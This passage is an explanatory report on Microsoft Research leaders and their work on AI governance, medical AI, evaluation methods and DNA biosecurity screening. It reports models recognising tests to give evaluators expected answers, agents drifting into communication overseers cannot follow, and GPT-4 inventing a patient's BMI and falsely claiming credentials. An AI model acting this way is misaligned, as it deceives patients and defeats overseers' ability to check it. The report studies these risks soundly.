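The Guardian originally misreported Horvitz as saying that the ban would "hold us back". Three days later it corrected the story and changed the headline to *Regulation ‘done properly’ can help with AI progress, says Microsoft chief scientist*. The fuller quotation suggests that he was paraphrasing people who say regulation would hold them back. In the corrected version, he defends regulation in general but doesn't give an opinion on the ban.

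Microsoft was reportedly lobbying for the ban at the time. Fred Humphries, who runs its US government affairs, said the company wanted federal safety rules for the most advanced models to override state ones, while leaving states free to act in their traditional areas. Horvitz's remarks are compatible with that policy, so they are weak evidence of a split between him and his employer. The Senate removed the ban from the bill that July.

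Horvitz was fairly hopeful in talks to students. The Tech's *Microsoft Chief Science Officer Dr. Eric Horvitz discusses the promises and perils* (2025) reports his view that AI can help people live healthier lives if they make the right choices. He also predicted that in 50 years today's transformers, the networks behind large language models, will look as primitive as a Franklin stove.

At Stanford in February 2026, Horvitz said that society would need decades to reorganise itself around AI, as it had with steam and electricity. He talked at length about deepfakes, convincing fake recordings made with AI. He has worked on a cryptographic "wax seal" that shows where a recording came from, but warned that people might misuse such tools to cast doubt on real footage.

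When a student asked Horvitz about safety assessments, he replied that at some point the companies producing AI models "become like electric power companies", according to The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026). The newspaper took him to mean that these companies cannot guarantee safety in every use.

The comparison between AI and electricity works for a hospital that buys a model trained on another hospital's patients. Horvitz pointed out that such models often fail at a new hospital, so the buyer has to test them on its own data. The comparison works less well for a model that can help someone design a pathogen, because the developer decides how that model is trained and what it will refuse to do, and electricity involves no such choices.

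### "A narrowing window to understand AI"

In June 2026 Horvitz and Robert West, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL, published an editorial in *Science*. They argue that people can usefully oversee an AI system without understanding its every parameter, because even partial understanding can reveal a risk before it becomes too deeply embedded to undo. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* describes several trends that Horvitz and West think are making even partial understanding harder.

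1. AI systems now help to design and refine other AI systems. Each round may improve performance while people learn less about how the improvement came about. Horvitz and West call this operational opacity. They want systems that contribute to their own development to produce explanations and supporting information that people can examine.
2. AI agents increasingly communicate with one another, and their exchanges may drift away from human language and reasoning. The agents would still understand each other, but outsiders would not. Horvitz and West call this interactional opacity, and want researchers to study groups of agents and encourage forms of communication that people can follow.
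3. Agents that work with someone for a long time can build a detailed model of that person, including fears and the need to belong. AI systems would then know more and more about people, who would know less and less about AI.
4. Models are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, and may give the answers that evaluators expect. Horvitz and West want tests that resemble real use, in addition to the usual benchmarks.

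They also worry that people will "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI" as it becomes part of everyday life.

The fourth trend complicates the first remedy. If a model can give evaluators the answers they expect, it can do the same when it explains its own design work. Its explanations would need to be checked against other evidence, such as measurements of what happens inside the network. Agents might also work faster in a private code than in English, so companies would need a reason to accept slower work in English.

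The editorial shows that Horvitz's views had changed a great deal since Asilomar. The 2009 panel doubted that computers would begin designing more intelligent computers, whereas Horvitz and West describe AI improving AI as something that already happens. They do not predict a runaway intelligence explosion. But in 2015 Horvitz had expected people to keep control by using AI carefully, which is difficult when they do not understand the systems.

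### What the committees and commissions produced

Horvitz has also helped to set up or served on a series of bodies that study AI or advise on it.

**The One Hundred Year Study on AI.** Horvitz and his wife funded this Stanford project, which brings experts together every five years to assess AI and its effects. Horvitz's founding memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), traces the project to the Asilomar panel and lists 18 topics, including the loss of control of AI. The first study panel, chaired by the computer scientist Peter Stone, deliberately gave loss of control no credence in its 2016 report and thought superhuman robots were probably not possible. Eight years later, Stone joined Horvitz in writing that humanity might be at a turning point. The study also started the AI Index, an annual collection of data on AI's progress.

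Horvitz was founding chair of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that AI scientists set up in 2016 to bring large technology companies together with universities and civil society groups. In 2019 the Partnership published a report on the software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The report set out ten requirements for such software and found that they were largely unmet.

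Aether is Microsoft's internal advisory committee on AI and ethics, which Horvitz founded and long chaired. It brings together senior leaders from across the company and has had working groups on safety, bias, explanation and cooperation between people and AI. In 2018 Horvitz told a conference at Carnegie Mellon that Microsoft had cut off "significant sales" because of the committee's advice. In other cases, he said, Microsoft had made the sale but written limits into the contract, such as a ban on using the product for face recognition. He did not name the customers, so outsiders cannot tell how much money Microsoft gave up.

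Horvitz was a member of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission urged the United States to state publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control that decision. Other groups had also asked for this.

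Horvitz served on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology under Biden and co-led studies in healthcare and biosciences, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Eric Horvitz, MD, PhD*. In a 2024 report on AI in scientific research, the council recommended giving more researchers access to computing power and data, and asking applicants for federal grants to plan for responsible use of AI.

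Horvitz testified at a Senate hearing on AI in November 2016 and before the Senate's cybersecurity subcommittee in May 2022. His written statement for the second hearing covered the use of AI to defend against cyberattacks, to carry them out, and to spread disinformation, as well as attacks on AI systems themselves. The Asilomar panel had speculated 13 years earlier that attackers might use AI.

### Can such bodies restrain companies?

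The main objection to this work is that a body led by companies cannot bind them. Aether gives advice, and Microsoft's executives decide whether to take it. The Partnership on AI depends on its members' consent. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020, writing that it had not found that the Partnership changed the attitude of member companies. Even the National Security Commission, a public body, had a former Google chief executive as chair, and its members included senior people from Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft.

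In slides for a 2022 lecture in Vienna, Horvitz presents self-regulation as one layer of governance, alongside professional standards, national and state laws, and international agreements. On this view, Aether can act on a particular sale long before a legislature does, and the law can later bind companies that have no such committee.

That is a reasonable defence of having a committee like Aether, and the cancelled sales show that its advice has sometimes cost Microsoft money. But Horvitz's committees have been better at spotting problems early than at getting them fixed, and the defence depends on the other layers existing. Companies influence whether they do. In 2025, Microsoft supported overriding some state laws before Congress had passed a federal law to replace them.

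### Lee on AI in medicine

Lee has concentrated on medicine, where the benefits and dangers of AI are easier to observe. He got early access to GPT-4 in the autumn of 2022. By his own account, he was sceptical at first, then annoyed that colleagues he respected seemed to have been fooled, but testing the model on medical problems changed his mind.

In the spring of 2023, Lee published a book, *The AI Revolution in Medicine*, with the journalist Carey Goldberg and the Harvard physician Isaac Kohane. That spring he also published an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* with Sébastien Bubeck of the "Sparks" team and Joseph Petro of Nuance, a Microsoft subsidiary that sells software for writing medical notes. Lee, Bubeck and Petro therefore all worked for a company with a commercial interest in the article's conclusions.

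The article reports that GPT-4 answered more than 90% of questions from the US medical licensing examination correctly. GPT-4 could also turn the transcript of a consultation into a doctor's note, but one note included a body mass index that it had made up, with no basis in the transcript.

Lee and his colleagues then opened a separate session and asked GPT-4 to compare the note with the transcript, and it found the error. This suggests a simple safeguard, though one success is little evidence of how many errors a second reading would miss. In another exchange, GPT-4 falsely claimed that it knew about a diabetes drug because it had a master's degree in public health and relatives with the disease. Such a claim is dangerous because a patient might well find it reassuring.

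In the book, Kohane recounts describing a newborn he had once treated to GPT-4, and GPT-4 correctly identified the baby's rare hormonal disorder. He was impressed but also worried, because millions of families would soon be able to ask for such advice and he could not see how anyone would certify that it was safe. Lee and his co-authors wanted doctors to use the technology but check its work, which protects patients only as long as doctors have time to check and keep doing it.

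In 2025 Lee revisited the book in a podcast series, asking clinicians, developers and others what he and his co-authors had got right and wrong. The book had predicted that AI would relieve doctors of paperwork. Software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note has since become common in American clinics, but how much time AI saves doctors is less certain. One of Lee's first guests was Christopher Longhurst of UC San Diego Health, where a study found that doctors using AI-drafted replies to patients spent about a fifth longer reading messages and no less time answering them. The replies were also longer, which patients may have welcomed.

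Lee has said much less about catastrophic risks. Horvitz, Scott and Gates all signed the extinction statement, but Lee is not among its first two hundred signatories. Neither Rick Rashid nor Igor Tsyganskiy appears to have taken a public position on whether people could lose control of AI.

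## What has Microsoft Research found out about AI's harms to society?

Researchers at Microsoft have studied harms that AI already causes, such as biased or insulting text, and harms that people might cause with it. FATE, a group that began in MSR's New York lab, studies fairness and how to measure AI systems' behaviour. Societal AI, a programme at the Beijing lab, studies AI's social effects and the values reflected in language models' output. Eric Horvitz led a study of whether AI-designed proteins could get past the safety checks at companies that sell DNA. That study had the clearest practical result, because suppliers of the checking software changed their products.

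### FATE and "Datasheets for Datasets"

FATE stands for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI. Its researchers draw on computer science, sociology, anthropology, law and other fields, and want computing techniques to be "both innovative and responsible", according to Microsoft Research's *FATE*. When a second team started in Montreal, Microsoft said the team would study how computer systems amplify systemic bias and discrimination, and would develop ways to reduce both.

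Timnit Gebru, who had trained in computer vision at Stanford, studied algorithmic bias as a postdoctoral researcher in the New York group before joining Google's ethical AI team, according to MITCNC's *Timnit Gebru*. In 2018 she, Hanna Wallach and five colleagues circulated "Datasheets for Datasets". An electronic component comes with a datasheet that gives its test results and recommended uses, but people who train AI models often receive data with no such record. The paper proposed that dataset creators answer standard questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, which uses suit it, and who will maintain it.

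Before training a model on a collection of face photographs, a developer could then learn that it contained few dark-skinned women. The datasheet would not supply the missing photographs, and its usefulness would depend on the quality of its author's answers.

### From a vague concept to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate generative AI face a problem that social scientists have worked on for over fifty years. Evaluators can't directly observe "reasoning" or "stereotyping", just as social scientists can't directly observe "democracy", and people disagree about what these words mean.

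Microsoft researchers write that AI researchers often go straight from a loose idea to a test. For example, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, define a stereotype only broadly. The paid workers who helped to build them had to rely on their own ideas of what a stereotype is, and could disagree about whether a true generalisation counts as one. It is therefore hard to know what the resulting scores measure.

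The paper adapts a method from political science and illustrates it with text that demeans social groups.

1. The evaluators begin with the broad concept, which covers every social group and every meaning of "demeaning".
2. They narrow it to an explicit definition. They might choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, then use research in social psychology and linguistics to list patterns that demean people, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. They decide to count each pattern and add up the counts.
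3. They build the instruments for counting. If people are to do it, the evaluators choose between linguists, members of the groups and cheaper crowdworkers, then write guidelines with examples and counterexamples and run pilot studies.
4. They collect a sample of the system's output and apply the instruments. Output from ordinary use would show what a typical user is likely to meet, while output from people trying to provoke the system would be more useful for designing safeguards.
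5. They check whether the scores mean what they are supposed to mean.

Under this scheme, a reply that compared a group to animals twice and to a disease once would score three. Simple addition gives a passing remark and a call for cruelty the same score if each matches one pattern, so evaluators who cared about severity would need a different rule. The method's advantage is that its second step puts the rule in writing, so they could see this limitation and argue about it.

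The last step includes several kinds of checks. A colleague might notice that the list of patterns leaves out common slurs. People with disabilities might object that it also leaves out calling them "inspirational". The scores should roughly agree with those from another instrument that counts the same patterns, and differ from those of one that measures only hostility. Evaluators should also consider what people will do with the scores. If a company suppressed all flagged text, it might censor the answer to a disabled person who wanted help writing about their own life.

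Wallach and colleagues want to separate the definition from the instruments partly so that more people can take part. A policymaker or a member of an affected group can dispute a written definition, but will struggle to find the same choice inside a scoring program.

They answer the objection that existing tests "kind of work" by arguing that this is no longer good enough now that companies use generative AI in so many settings. They also point out that scores on some mathematics tests vary with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning. They do not discuss the "Sparks" paper, but it also went straight from a broad definition to its tests.

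*Position* makes its case with arguments and examples, but doesn't include a trial showing that evaluations designed this way lead to better decisions than ordinary ones. Such a trial would be the most persuasive answer to a developer who thinks the method is too much work. Wallach and colleagues accept that better measurements do not automatically produce better policies.

### Measuring a model's values

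Xing Xie, who leads Societal AI in Beijing, spent years on data mining and recommender systems before turning to the social effects of large language models. The programme's 2025 white paper sets out ten research questions, including how to fit AI to the values of different cultures, how to evaluate it on unforeseen tasks, how it will change work and how regulation should adapt.

To study values, Xie's group used the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic human values, which he found across many cultures. They include security, tradition, benevolence and power. In "Value FULCRA" (2024), the group labelled thousands of language model responses according to which of these values each one upheld or went against. This gave each response a profile across all ten values, whereas most safety tests only mark a response as safe or unsafe. The group reported that these profiles covered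 the risks developers already tested for and could also help identify new ones.

Giving the model a questionnaire written for people would be easier but may not produce reliable results, because a model that describes itself as honest may still mislead a user, and a small change of wording may change its answer. In a 2023 paper that Wallach and colleagues cite with approval, Xie's group had warned against naively using human tests on AI and recommended that researchers first define the quality they want to measure and then design a test for it.

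Labelling a model's responses to ordinary requests is better than asking the model about itself. But it still measures what the model writes, which may be a poor guide to what an agent does over a long task with access to email or a bank account. Researchers could test whether a model's value profile predicts its conduct in a different setting, a check that Wallach and colleagues call predictive validity.

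In remarks that Microsoft Research published in December 2025, Xie said the group's Value Compass project offered "early insights" into how AI might deal with cultural differences. He expected that researchers would soon measure how AI interacts, adapts and builds long-term trust, as well as what it knows. His forecast goes beyond the current evidence that value scores predict behaviour.

### The protein design study

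Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for genes that could produce toxins or parts of dangerous viruses. In autumn 2023 Horvitz began to worry that AI tools for designing proteins would make this screening unreliable. He investigated with Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer on his staff, and they brought in DNA makers, suppliers of screening software and biosecurity specialists, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. Horvitz's post is company-wide, so MSR cannot take all the credit.

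In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used open-source design software to create variants of harmful proteins and tested whether screening software would flag them. They started with 72 proteins and produced roughly 76,000 variants, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The four commercial screening systems they tested reliably recognised the original proteins but missed many of the variants, heise online's *Study* reports.

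One system flagged only about 23% of the variants, according to Ticong's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (2025). After most suppliers upgraded their software, average detection reached 72%. The figures are not directly comparable, because the first is for a single system and the second is an average.

The 72% average also understates how well the repair worked, since the upgraded systems caught nearly all of the most hazardous designs. Science News reports that about 3% of variants still got through. That fits a 72% average only if the 3% refers to the most hazardous variants, those most likely to work like the originals.

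The same researchers returned to the problem in July 2026 with *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. They report that two of four upgraded systems passed a harder test without further changes, and that the other two improved after another upgrade.

Nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening for genes*, Natalio Krasnogor, who works on synthetic biology at Newcastle University, took the risk seriously but stressed that turning a design into enough working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. Laboratory tests would show how many variants work, but the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall pointed out in Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025) that treaties against biological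 weapons might forbid such tests.

Jens Meiler of Vanderbilt University complained to heise online that the study made it look as though scientists had ignored the subject, when they had been working on it for two or three years. His point about credit is fair, but it doesn't affect the finding that commercial systems had a gap.

James Diggans, a co-author who heads biosecurity at the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, said that Twist had referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years, which suggests that few people try to buy dangerous genes openly. However, that count cannot include orders that the software failed to flag, and the study had found that such failures could happen.

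### Why some of the data are under controlled access

Horvitz's team kept the project confidential for ten months while it worked on repairs, as security researchers do when they find a flaw in software. The team then consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts about how much to publish. Some wanted everything published so that other researchers could repeat and extend the work, while others feared that the details would help an attacker.

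The team compromised by publishing the main findings and giving the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, researchers who want the data or code tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard and can release items when the risk has passed. Microsoft's team also gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the scheme running, an idea it took from the One Hundred Year Study on AI.

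David Relman of Stanford recalled for Michigan Public an earlier team that used AI to propose tens of thousands of possible nerve agents and withheld the structures. Readers had to take that study's most alarming results on trust, whereas approved researchers can check Wittmann's, though a committee decides who gets approved. The scheme also protects only the data from Wittmann's team, because the design tools are open source.

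### Effects on products and industry

The best evidence that research changed a Microsoft product concerns face analysis. "Gender Shades" (2018), by Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Gebru, then at MSR, tested three companies' software for classifying faces as male or female. Microsoft's made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but misclassified about 21% of darker-skinned women. That June, Microsoft announced that it had improved the software using more varied photographs and had cut errors for darker-skinned people by up to 20 times. The study had publicly named Microsoft, so embarrassment may have prompted the changes as much as the findings did.

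Datasheets spread more quietly. A 2021 version of the paper reported that Microsoft, Google and IBM had begun trying them out in product teams, which does not mean the companies required them. There is even less evidence that the measurement work influenced Microsoft's products. A footnote in *Position* describes one of its examples as a real case from evaluating generative AI "in an industry context", and FATE works closely with another Microsoft group, the Sociotechnical Alignment Center. Neither fact shows that Microsoft changed or delayed a product because of a measurement.

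The protein study changed screening software that DNA companies use around the world, but some sellers do not screen orders at all, as Ticong notes. Microsoft has since described screening as largely voluntary and uneven, and has called for stronger requirements and enforcement, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft urges stronger biosecurity safeguards as AI transforms biotechnology*. In *Beyond Sequence Similarity*, Able, Alexanian and colleagues, including Horvitz and Wittmann, argue for a different kind of screening, based on what a sequence does.

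FATE and Societal AI probably both still exist in late 2026, though the evidence for FATE is more recent. At the start of September, two weeks before AI Frontiers moved to Microsoft AI, Microsoft Research still described FATE on its website as a working group. In February, its members included Wallach, by then a Microsoft vice president, and Solon Barocas and Kate Crawford, both known for their work on the social effects of AI. Xie was still setting out plans for Societal AI in December 2025.
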